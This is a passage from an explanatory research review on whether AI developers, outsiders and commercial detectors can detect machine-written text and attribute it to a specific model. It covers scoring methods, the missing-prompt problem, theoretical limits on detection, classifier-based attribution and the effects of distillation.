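$$\tilde{\mu} = \sum_j \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<j}) \, \log p(v \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $q$ is the second model and $p$ is the scoring model. The detector calculates how probable tokens sampled from the second model would be under the scoring model, on average, and compares the probability of the actual text with that. Binoculars makes nearly the same comparison but divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. IRM compares a chat model with its base version, so it detects what chat training changed.

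With a developer's access, $p$ can be the chat model that wrote the text and $q$ the base model it was trained from. This avoids the problem that plain draws average zero. Even when the software draws each token without any tilt, the chat model's text is more probable under the chat model than the base model's more varied choices are. Human writing is closer to the base model's choices, so its probability rises less from $q$ to $p$.

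For text from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, Wang and colleagues report these AUROCs, averaged over seven datasets:

| Method | Surrogate | Source model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.794 | 0.870 | +0.076 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (two models) | 0.515 | 0.913 | +0.398 |
| Binoculars (two models) | 0.521 | 0.924 | +0.403 |
| IRM (two models) | 0.658 | 0.952 | +0.294 |
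| Average entropy | 0.837 | 0.805 | −0.032 |
| RelPPR | 0.887 | 0.744 | −0.143 |
| Best method in each column | 0.887 | 0.952 | +0.065 |

The two-model methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, were barely better than guessing with the small Qwen surrogates. Both scored above 0.9 when they used OLMo and its base version instead.

Two methods do worse with the source model than with a surrogate. One is RelPPR, which Wang and colleagues designed for outsiders. It measures how sharply entropy rises and falls along a text, relative to the text's average entropy. Chat models tend to alternate more than human writers do between stretches where the next word is nearly certain and points where the text could go several ways. RelPPR was the best method with a surrogate but one of the worst with the source model, so a developer using it with its own model would do worse than an outsider using it with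 a surrogate.

Comparing the best method in each column is the fairest way to measure how much access helps, and it gives a gain of 0.065 for this model. For the other three source models, the gain is 0.110 (OLMo-3-7B), 0.052 (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.043 (Qwen3.5-35B). Methods that usually improve with access don't always do so. For example, on Gemma 4's text, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.693 to 0.466 when the source model did the scoring.

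The two-model methods' gains were also huge in good part because the chosen surrogate happened to work badly. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with Falcon 7B, a much older model, Binoculars rose from 0.521 to 0.827 on the same OLMo text, which reduces its gain from source access to about 0.10. RelPPR fell from 0.887 to 0.602. An outsider who doesn't know the source can't tell in advance which combination will work. A developer can generate as many test texts as it likes from the model it suspects and pick the best method before it looks at the suspect text. Its practical advantage is therefore larger than in the best-against-best figures.

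Access to the base model may be part of that advantage too. Wang and colleagues left Mistral Small 4 out of the source-model test because no matching base version was available, though its developer presumably has one. So even when a model's weights are public, outsiders may lack its base version, one of the two models the strongest methods need.

Access to the source model did little to improve detection of very short texts. On answers to biomedical questions, which were only about 33 tokens long, the best average AUROC was 0.70 with surrogate models and 0.68 with the source models. The technical vocabulary may also have lowered these scores, since Wang and colleagues note that human text full of specialist terms shows machine-like swings in entropy.

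### The missing prompt

When a chat model writes a text, each token's probability depends on the prompt as well as on the preceding tokens. Someone who finds the text online usually has only the text. So the developer wants to compute the first of these probabilities and can compute only the second:

$$p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_{<i}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Suppose the prompt was "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper called Odalys." With the prompt, the name is a likely choice when the keeper first appears. Without the prompt, its probability there might be one in a million, which counts as evidence that the model didn't write the text, even though the prompt practically told it to use that name. After the first mention, the name is part of the text, so its probability is higher when it appears again. An instruction about style affects more of the story. If the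 prompt asked for the voice of a bored teenager, word choices throughout may have low probabilities when the prompt is missing.

Gehrmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that hidden opening text would change the probabilities "even if we have access to the model". In their first informal checks, the opening's effect on GPT-2's output seemed to fade fairly quickly, and they called for a proper study. Modern chat models follow an instruction for much longer, so that early result offers little reassurance.

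Wang and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continue the same human openings twice, once directly and once with an instruction wrapped around the opening. With the Qwen surrogates, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.715 on the direct continuations to 0.515 on the instructed ones. On most datasets, this was because the two surrogates' predictions of the next token were more certain or more alike, so the expected log-probability rose towards the actual one and the excess disappeared. The hidden instruction did not make the text much less probable on those datasets. Only the stories were like the Odalys example, with text that was less probable under the surrogates.

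The prompt was also hidden in the source-model tests, so the 0.952 for OLMo is what a developer can achieve without it, at least on texts of this kind. Two-model scoring seems to work fairly well without the prompt, but methods that have the model write alternatives work badly. DNA-GPT cuts off the end of a text, has the model continue it several times, and compares the results with the original. Without the prompt, the new continuations diverge from the original, and DNA-GPT reached only 0.765 on OLMo's text even when OLMo wrote the continuations.

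The contrast is even larger for LastDE++, which compares how token probabilities vary along a text with how they vary in sampled alternatives. With the source model scoring, it had an AUROC of 0.986 on news articles in the tests by Guo and colleagues, where mostly base models continued a text. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, where chat models followed hidden instructions, it had 0.416, worse than guessing. The two sets of tests also used different models, so the instructions may not explain all of the drop.

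In principle, a developer could get round the problem by averaging over every prompt that a user might have typed:

$$P(x) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(x \mid c) \;\ge\; P(c^*)\,P(x \mid c^*)$$

Here $c$ runs over all possible prompts and $c^*$ is the real one. By the inequality, if the real prompt had a chance of one in 2<sup>60</sup>, about one in a billion billion, then not knowing it lowers the text's base-2 log-probability by at most 60, or 0.2 per token over 300 tokens. Not knowing the prompt should therefore matter little for a long text from a short, ordinary prompt, but it may remove nearly all the evidence that the model wrote a short text from a long and unusual prompt.

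Nobody can compute a text's average probability over all possible prompts, and running the model with no prompt doesn't give that average. A developer could guess a likely prompt from the text, for example by having a model propose a few, and score the text under each. But a good guess also makes a human text on the same subject more probable, so the developer would have to guess prompts for its human comparison texts and score them the same way before setting a threshold.

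### Sampling settings

A single-model score depends on how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, so the sampling settings matter a great deal. Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on the same five models under several settings. Sampling with a top-p of 0.96 raised its AUROC from 0.989 to 0.998 with the source model, and from 0.968 to 0.993 with surrogates. A temperature of 0.8 raised both to about 0.999. At either setting, an outsider using surrogates could therefore do practically as well as the developer. The AUROC of plain average log-probability also rose, from 0.868 to 0.978, at a temperature of 0.8.

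Sampling settings may explain part of the difference between the results on chat models. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts of 2023 were generated at a temperature of 0.8. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-k of 50 in their main tests, which made the sampling much more random. They found that every detector they tested at different settings did worse as sampling became more random.

A developer that lets customers choose the temperature therefore lets them influence how recognisable the output is. A frequency penalty also matters, because it makes the software less likely to repeat tokens it has already used and so pushes the text away from the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. On paper abstracts written by GPT-5, Guo and colleagues found that older detectors performed clearly worse as the penalty rose, while their own remained fairly steady.

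### Editing and paraphrasing

Light editing does limited harm to detection. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced almost a quarter of the words in machine-written news articles with text from another model, five words at a time, DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8. They scored the articles with the source model, so the test resembles a developer checking whether its own model wrote a partly revised text.

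Rewriting the whole text lowers detection far more. The heaviest paraphrasing that Krishna and colleagues tried cut DetectGPT's detection of GPT-2's text from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a 1% false positive rate. Fast-DetectGPT was less affected on ChatGPT's text, with its AUROC falling from 0.962 to 0.867 after a small model paraphrased the text sentence by sentence. But Bao and colleagues noticed that the paraphrased sentences no longer fitted together well. To test whether this caused the drop, they swapped two neighbouring words in each long sentence of ChatGPT's original text, and the AUROC fell by about as much, to 0.857. A few small errors can therefore hide a text as well as a full paraphrase does, because each one introduces a token to which the model gives a very low probability.

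Text can become harder to detect when the source model paraphrases it, even though every word is still the model's own. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 write abstracts and then rewrite them to sound more human. With GPT-J, a model from 2021, as the surrogate, Uncertainty++ had an AUROC of 0.941 on the originals and 0.776 on the rewritten ones. The drop is partly due to the missing-prompt problem, since the detector didn't have the prompt asking GPT-5 to sound human. Only OpenAI could rerun this test with GPT-5's own probabilities. Results on open chat models suggest that doing so would recover some of the loss, especially if OpenAI also used GPT-5's base model.

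### From detection to attribution

All these AUROCs measure detection. The source model has an advantage in attribution that the usual tests don't measure. OPT-125M is a good surrogate because it gives high scores to text from nearly every model, which makes it useless for telling those models apart. The larger models that Mireshghallah and colleagues tested were poor at detecting other models' text, but a developer trying to pick out its own model's text would want that. OPT-6.7B, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.91 on its own text and 0.58 on ChatGPT's, so a high score from it was much stronger evidence that it had written the text than that ChatGPT had.

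Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When smaller OPT models scored OPT-6.7B's text, they reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, almost as high as OPT-6.7B's own. A developer might therefore recognise its model family without being sure which member wrote a text. Bao and colleagues suggested scoring a text under several candidate models and choosing the best match, but did not test this. A developer can get the necessary probabilities only from its own models and open-weight ones, so it can't check whether a closed rival would assign the text a higher probability.

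## Is there a limit that no access can overcome?

Better methods may get more out of a model's probabilities than current ones do, but no detector that works from the text alone can separate two sources that write alike. The limit depends on how much the sources differ and how much text there is. A few hundred words of ordinary prose probably allow very good detection, while short texts, fixed answers and near copies of a model allow little or none. A developer's access to its model can help it get closer to the limit but can't raise it.

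### How far apart are the sources?

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 for sources that write identically and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Suppose a model opens 50% of its emails with "Hello", 30% with "Hi" and 20% with "Dear", while people use these openings 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The TV between the model's openings and people's is 0.1. A detector that flags every "Hello" catches 50% of the model's emails and wrongly flags 40% of people's. No rule based on the openings alone can achieve a gap larger than 10 percentage points.

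The same holds for any detector and any two sources:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{TV}$$

By adding this up over all false positive rates, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
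|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate therefore requires sources that barely overlap. Even the best detector may not reach these ceilings. For the email openings, its AUROC is 0.565, below the ceiling of 0.595.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder because better models imitate human writing more closely. There are far too many possible texts to measure the total variation distance (TV) between human and model writing directly, so they tested simplified versions. In one, small networks learned artificial three-token sequences, and larger networks came closer to the true probabilities. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, and larger GPT-2 models produced sequences closer to those in web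 pages. But all these models were trained only to imitate text, so the trend may not apply to chat models, whose later training moves them away from human writing.

Later results suggest that it doesn't, at least for ordinary prompts. Since the gap between the two rates can't exceed the TV, a good detector proves that the sources are far apart. The error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured for the commercial detector Pangram imply a TV of roughly 0.97 or more between the 2025 models' passages and the human ones. The distance could be much smaller for a model trained to imitate a particular person or group.

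### Why more text helps

The TV in the bound is the distance between the two sources' distributions over whatever the detector sees. If it sees twenty posts from one account, the relevant distance is between sets of twenty posts, which is larger than the distance between single posts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, unless the sources are identical. In the paper's formula, the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single samples, so halving that distance quadruples the number. A second version of the formula accounts for related sentences, which add less information than independent ones.

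The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* presents the first result as an impossibility and the second as a "hidden possibility". The two results are compatible because they apply the same inequality to different amounts of text.

The reply's experiments are less convincing than its mathematics. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.97 when they analysed runs of six words instead of single words. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, since most six-word runs occur only once in a few hundred passages and so seem unique to one source. They also found that a simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when given two texts from the same source instead of one. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent text would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something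 else in the set-up probably helped too.

How quickly text length helps is easiest to calculate when the developer knows both sources, for example its own model and an open-weight rival. The best possible test then compares the text's probabilities under the two models. Suppose that, on the rival's text, the rival's log-probability is higher than the developer's model's by 0.05 nats per token on average (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Each token is then typically about 5% more probable under the rival. If the developer fixes the false positive rate, the share of its own model's texts that the test misses falls roughly as

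$$e^{-0.05n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. That gives about 0.37 at 20 tokens and 0.00005 at 200.

This asymptotic rate describes how fast the miss rate eventually shrinks as texts get longer, but it can greatly underestimate the miss rate at any particular length. The last column below shows the actual miss rate in a simple case where the evidence from each token follows a bell curve with the same spread for both models.

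| Tokens | $e^{-0.05n}$ | Miss rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 0.000000002 | 0.00003 |

At 200 tokens, the miss rate is over 300 times the figure from the formula, but doubling the length to 400 tokens nearly eliminates the misses.

Radvand and Duenyas prove a lower bound on detection error that holds for text of any length, at least for sources that draw each token independently from fixed probabilities. In this example, the miss rate and the false positive rate for a text of $n$ tokens must add up to at least half of $e^{-0.05n}$. At 20 tokens, the bound is 18%, whatever method the developer uses.

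### When the other source is unknown

A developer usually can't run the best possible test, because it doesn't have the probabilities from a rival's closed model and nobody can compute how likely human writers were to produce a given text. It therefore needs a test that uses only its own model.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves a result that makes such a test possible. A text's log-perplexity is its average negative log-probability per token, which measures how surprising the text is to a model. In a long text that the model wrote, the log-perplexity is almost always close to the model's average entropy across positions, because some tokens are more surprising than expected and others less, and the differences average out. Only a tiny fraction of all grammatical texts meet this condition.

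Radvand and Duenyas turned this into a test. For a suspected model A, they compute

$$D = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_A(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_A(i)$$

where $p_A(x_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and $H_A(i)$ is A's entropy at that point. This is the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score with the sign reversed, divided by the length of the text. If A wrote the text, $D$ settles near 0. If another source wrote it, the first term drifts towards a different value, the cross-entropy, which is how surprising that source's writing is to A on average. The test attributes the text to A if $D$ is within a chosen distance of 0.

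The probabilities must account for the sampling settings. Text sampled at a low temperature is more predictable than the model's unadjusted probabilities imply, so $D$ would settle below 0 unless the developer adjusts for the temperature. If a top-k limit restricts the software to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a text with any token outside that limit can't be the model's unaltered output. But a user can introduce such a token by changing a single word of the model's output.

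A three-word language shows what the test can and can't detect. Suppose A picks the first word half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Its entropy is then 1.5 bits.

| Source | Share of each word | Average surprise to A | $D$ in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The test can recognise B as a different source if the text is long enough. It can never recognise C, even though C never uses the third word, because it compares only averages, and C's choices are on average exactly as surprising to A as A's own. A developer who knew C's habits would quickly tell C from A, since A would go 20 words without using the third word only about 0.3% of the time.

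### How strong is the guarantee?

Radvand and Duenyas prove that both error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text. The guarantee against false positives holds only for other sources whose text has an average surprisal under A that differs from A's entropy by some minimum amount. C violates that condition. The developer can't check the condition for an unknown source, so it has to assume a minimum difference.

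The version of the guarantee in the main part of their paper is too weak to use on an essay. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a cutoff of 0.5 nats per token, it takes about 187,000 tokens, longer than most novels, to guarantee a miss rate of 1%. A version in the appendix is much tighter. It treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, adds a correction so that A's own text still averages 0, and sets the cutoff at half the minimum difference, $\varepsilon$. Each error rate is then at most

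$$2\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/95.4}$$

If the sources differ by 1 nat per token, which Radvand and Duenyas consider a common gap between human and machine text, 506 tokens are enough to keep both error rates below 1%. If they differ by half a nat, it takes about 2,000 tokens, which is longer than many essays.

In practice the test needs much less text. Radvand and Duenyas had three open models each continue the first 30 tokens of 500 human texts of each kind, then compared the results with the originals. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught:

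| Model | News | Wikipedia passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen 32B | 100% | 72% | 100% |

The researchers included Erebus because it had trained on novels and stories, which they thought might make its fiction harder to detect, but it didn't. Factual text was the hardest to detect, perhaps because facts leave both people and models fewer ways to continue a passage. The Binoculars detector caught only 26% of Qwen's Wikipedia passages. Accuracy mostly stopped improving once passages reached somewhere between 30 and 150 tokens, and Wikipedia passages needed the most text.

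These experiments don't fully test the guarantee. They used a one-sided test that flags any text with a low enough $D$, including text more predictable than the model's own, and all the comparison texts were written by humans. Bland prose from a rival's model might be just as predictable to the suspected model, in which case the one-sided test would attribute it to the wrong developer.

### Where the guarantee fails

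For OpenAI's example of a list of prime numbers, both terms of $D$ and their difference are close to 0. The test therefore attributes every correct copy to the model, including those that people typed. The same can happen with a famous speech or a standard licence that the model has memorised.

The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the prompt. Without the prompt, the developer is in effect testing whether the text came from its model with no instructions, and $D$ may drift away from 0 even on the model's own text.

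Editing creates a similar problem, because the text comes from both the model and the editor, and the developer knows only the model's probabilities. Radvand and Duenyas tested edits using a small surrogate model. At a 5% false positive rate, swapping words for synonyms cut detection from 82.5% to 48.6%, while paraphrasing cut it only to 74.2%. Sadasivan and colleagues had one Llama 2 model repeatedly paraphrase news articles written by a larger one. At a 1% false positive rate, a threshold on average log-probability caught 99.2% of the original articles, 65.2% after one round of paraphrasing and 47.6% after five.

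Related models can be hard to tell apart even when the developer can compute the probability that every candidate gives a text. In another experiment, Radvand and Duenyas attributed 300-token texts to whichever of four open models gave them the highest probability. False positive rates never exceeded 2%, and the method missed at most 4% of the texts by Qwen and Falcon. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia passages, but none of the texts by its older relative, Llama 2. Two successive versions of one company's model could be even more similar. Exact copies of an open-weight model give every text the same probability, so no amount of text can show whether the developer or a stranger ran the model.

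### Why stored outputs escape the limit

The limit applies to detectors that judge a text by how likely each source was to write it. It does not apply to a developer that searches its stored outputs to check whether its model did write the text. Suppose people and the model wrote in exactly the same way, so that the TV was 0, and any particular 300-token text had a probability of 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. The search would find all of the model's unedited texts in the store. If the store held a trillion outputs, a text that a person wrote independently would match one of them with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>78</sup>. The search would therefore separate the two almost perfectly, although no detector working from the text alone could do better than guessing.

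Matching a text against stored outputs works only because long texts rarely repeat by chance. A list of primes might match thousands of stored outputs even if a person typed it.

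## Can outsiders do as well from samples alone?

Anyone with an account can buy thousands of texts from a model and train a program to recognise other texts it wrote. If such a program works as well as anything the developer could build, the developer's special access adds little. Outsiders are very good at telling which leading company's model wrote an ordinary, unedited text. They do much worse with some new versions, with models that learned from another company's output, and with text in a style the user specified. A developer can study its own new versions before outsiders can, but it has little advantage when a rival's model imitates its own.

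### Training a classifier

To train a classifier, a tester gives several models the same prompts, so that a reply's topic doesn't reveal its source. The tester then labels each reply with the model that wrote it. The classifier learns to predict the labels using most of the replies, and the tester checks its predictions on the rest.

A simple classifier counts words and phrases. If $x_w$ measures how prominent phrase $w$ is in a text, the program learns a weight $a_{k,w}$ for each phrase and each model $k$ and adds the weighted counts to a constant $b_k$ to get a score for each model:

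$$s_k = b_k + \sum_w a_{k,w}\,x_w$$

It then turns these scores into probabilities in the same way that a language model does for tokens.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text samples alone were enough to distinguish GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from each. Counting phrases identified the right model 85.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. "Certainly" and "such as" pointed to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. A language model fine-tuned for the task was right 97.1% of the time.

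To find out which traits mattered, they altered the texts in various ways and retrained the classifier each time:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Headings, lists and bold type only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
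| A paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice carries most of the information, but layout and openings each carry a lot too. The first token of a reply was enough for about 50% accuracy. The results for paraphrases and translations show that the models also differ in what they say. But these results overstate how well the method would work in a real investigation, because the classifier had trained on texts that the same program had rewritten in the same way, and an investigator seldom knows how a text was rewritten.

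Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used a simpler classifier on text from models in eight families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right for 81% of the original texts, 72% of full paraphrases, and 56% of paraphrases that were also stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation.

### Asking a current model

By late 2026, an outsider no longer needed to train anything. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then gave each text to a current model and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates.

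Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right about 98% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol only 59%. All of them did badly on texts from the other eight companies, and even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. The prompt specified that an AI had written the text, so the test doesn't show how often the models would attribute a person's writing to one of these companies.

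The models also explained their answers. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and a missing comma before "and" in lists. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés, piled-up adjectives and invented sources. These explanations may not accurately describe how the models reached their answers, but the three best models gave similar ones.

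*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models became more like themselves between 2024 and 2026, but not more like one another, even though companies train on overlapping data. The overall meaning of the models' answers converged, while their wording and conversational habits grew further apart.

Identifying the exact model is much harder than identifying the company. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. Training on samples from every candidate, as a developer could, helps only somewhat. Sun and colleagues reached 59.8% accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would give 25%. Modarres and colleagues reached 61% to 72% in distinguishing pairs of Llama models using all their features, compared with 50% for guessing.

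### How accurate are commercial detectors?

The makers of commercial detectors don't have the access that developers have, and their detectors only classify texts as human or machine-written. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all written before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI texts, either from a short prompt or in imitation of five passages by one of those authors.

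| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI texts missed, short prompt | AI texts missed, imitated style | Imitated scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a short prompt. But when the models were shown five examples of someone's writing, each detector missed at least a tenth of their texts. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing.

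In the largest of these tests, Desai and colleagues found that a later version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which was just asked for its opinion, flagged one. Both caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. One of the authors works for Pangram. Even with no false positives in 9,687 documents, Pangram's actual false positive rate could still be about 0.03%.

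Detectors make more errors on short texts. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words, and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. GPTZero missed 20% of the very short restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Pangram missed 7%.

Detection also depends on which model wrote the text. At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 3% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's passages and 37% of Claude Opus 4's. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool for disguising them, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught most. GPTZero's developer says that the researchers read the wrong field of the tool's output, and that GPTZero did better than Pangram in the company's own rerun.

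These results don't show how well the detectors work on text by people writing in a second language. Both Jabarian and Imas and Epoch AI report errors by genre and model, but not by the writer's first language.

### When a person and a model share the work

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the same version of Pangram that missed none of Epoch AI's short-prompt texts, and it did far worse. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce human abstracts to key points and then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled about a third of the rewritten ones fully human, ranging from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

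*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, depending on when the originals had appeared. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The paper treats these flags as potential false positives because a person wrote the originals, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno count a rewritten abstract that Pangram doesn't flag as a miss. In both tests, Pangram flagged roughly two thirds or more of the human abstracts that an AI had reworded. Whether that is too many or too few depends on whether "written by AI" refers to the ideas or the wording. A developer asking whether its model "wrote" a text also has to decide which of these it means.

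Some detectors label such cases "mixed", and their users must decide whether to count that as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" as AI and accepting low-confidence verdicts together raised the false positive rate about tenfold. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and Pangram gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, even with "mixed" counted as AI. Pangram labelled 108 of those articles AI and GPTZero labelled them human.

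### New versions

A classifier learns from the models that exist when its maker collects the samples. To test how this affects detection of newer models, Nakajima and Mizuno trained some detectors on the version being checked and others only on the same company's earlier versions. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version being checked caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. A developer is roughly in this position, because it can sample a model before releasing it. An outsider on release day is closer to having only the earlier versions.

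For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor in the study, detectors trained on older versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95%. But they caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. These two models' vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. An outsider can measure such a shift from a modest sample, and so quickly find out that a detector needs retraining.

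Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A developer that wants to recognise its old models' texts therefore has to keep its old detectors, or keep the old models and train new detectors on their output.

Trying to detect every model at once leads to more errors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors, 11.9% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one. (If the detectors' errors were independent, the share would be $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or about 21%, but they often erred on the same abstracts.) A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8%, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A developer interested only in its own latest model can avoid this trade-off by using one dedicated detector. The one for Muse-Glimmer caught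 97% of its rewrites.

Such a detector recognises machine text but can't necessarily tell whose model wrote it. One trained on GPT-4o's output also detected 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3.

Attribution also becomes less accurate when new model versions appear. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text from the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The classifier that used Sun and colleagues' method was 99.6% accurate on further texts from those versions, but 72% accurate on texts from the three newer ones. Its accuracy fell less, to 95%, when the old versions wrote new kinds of text under instructions to adopt a persona.

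Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, uses samples of each family's writing to adapt an open model into a rough imitation of that family. It then checks which imitation gives the suspect text's tokens the highest probabilities, limiting how much any one token can count so that a few odd words can't decide the result. ATLAS was 84% accurate on the newer versions.

### Models that learned from one another

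Developers often train a model on another model's output, which is called distillation when the aim is to pass on abilities. The trained model can also pick up the other model's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. It may therefore be easier for a classifier to detect whose text a model was trained on than whose weights it started with.

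That is a problem for a developer looking for modified copies of its own open-weight model, because fine-tuning might replace the traits that would have identified the copy. Modarres and colleagues found that even light fine-tuning on mathematics problems can change a model's writing enough for a classifier to tell it from the original.

Identifying a model from samples is also a problem for a developer whose model others have imitated. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and did the same with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported both companies for distilling Claude. The detectors pointed to specific habits of Claude's, such as its dry wit, which they found far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. That suggests they were not just naming a famous company, as detectors may do when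 they don't know the real source.

Suppose Anthropic used such a detector on 1,000 texts, half by Claude and half by Kimi K3. The detector would attribute nearly all of Claude's 500 texts to Claude, but also at least 445 of Kimi's, so only about 53% of its attributions to Claude would be right.

Even without distillation, a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of models will pick the wrong one whenever the true source isn't on the list, because its probabilities for the listed models always add up to 1. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set, their classifier attributed 83% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT.

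Letting an attribution tool reject every candidate doesn't reliably stop it from naming the wrong one. When Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from, it attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Their test for "none of these" rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from any of the seven recent models tested, including Kimi K2.6. In a separate test, Fable 5.2 could name any company, and it correctly named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 77% of the Kimi K2.6 texts. At least some of ATLAS's errors therefore came from the short list of candidates.

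### What the developer keeps

Unlimited samples give a developer only a limited advantage, because accuracy levels off as training texts are added. Sun and colleagues' classifiers stopped improving at about 10,000 training texts per model. ATLAS reached 80% accuracy on new versions with only 1,000 texts per family, and about 84% with 30,000. Most outsiders who are serious about attribution can collect that many.

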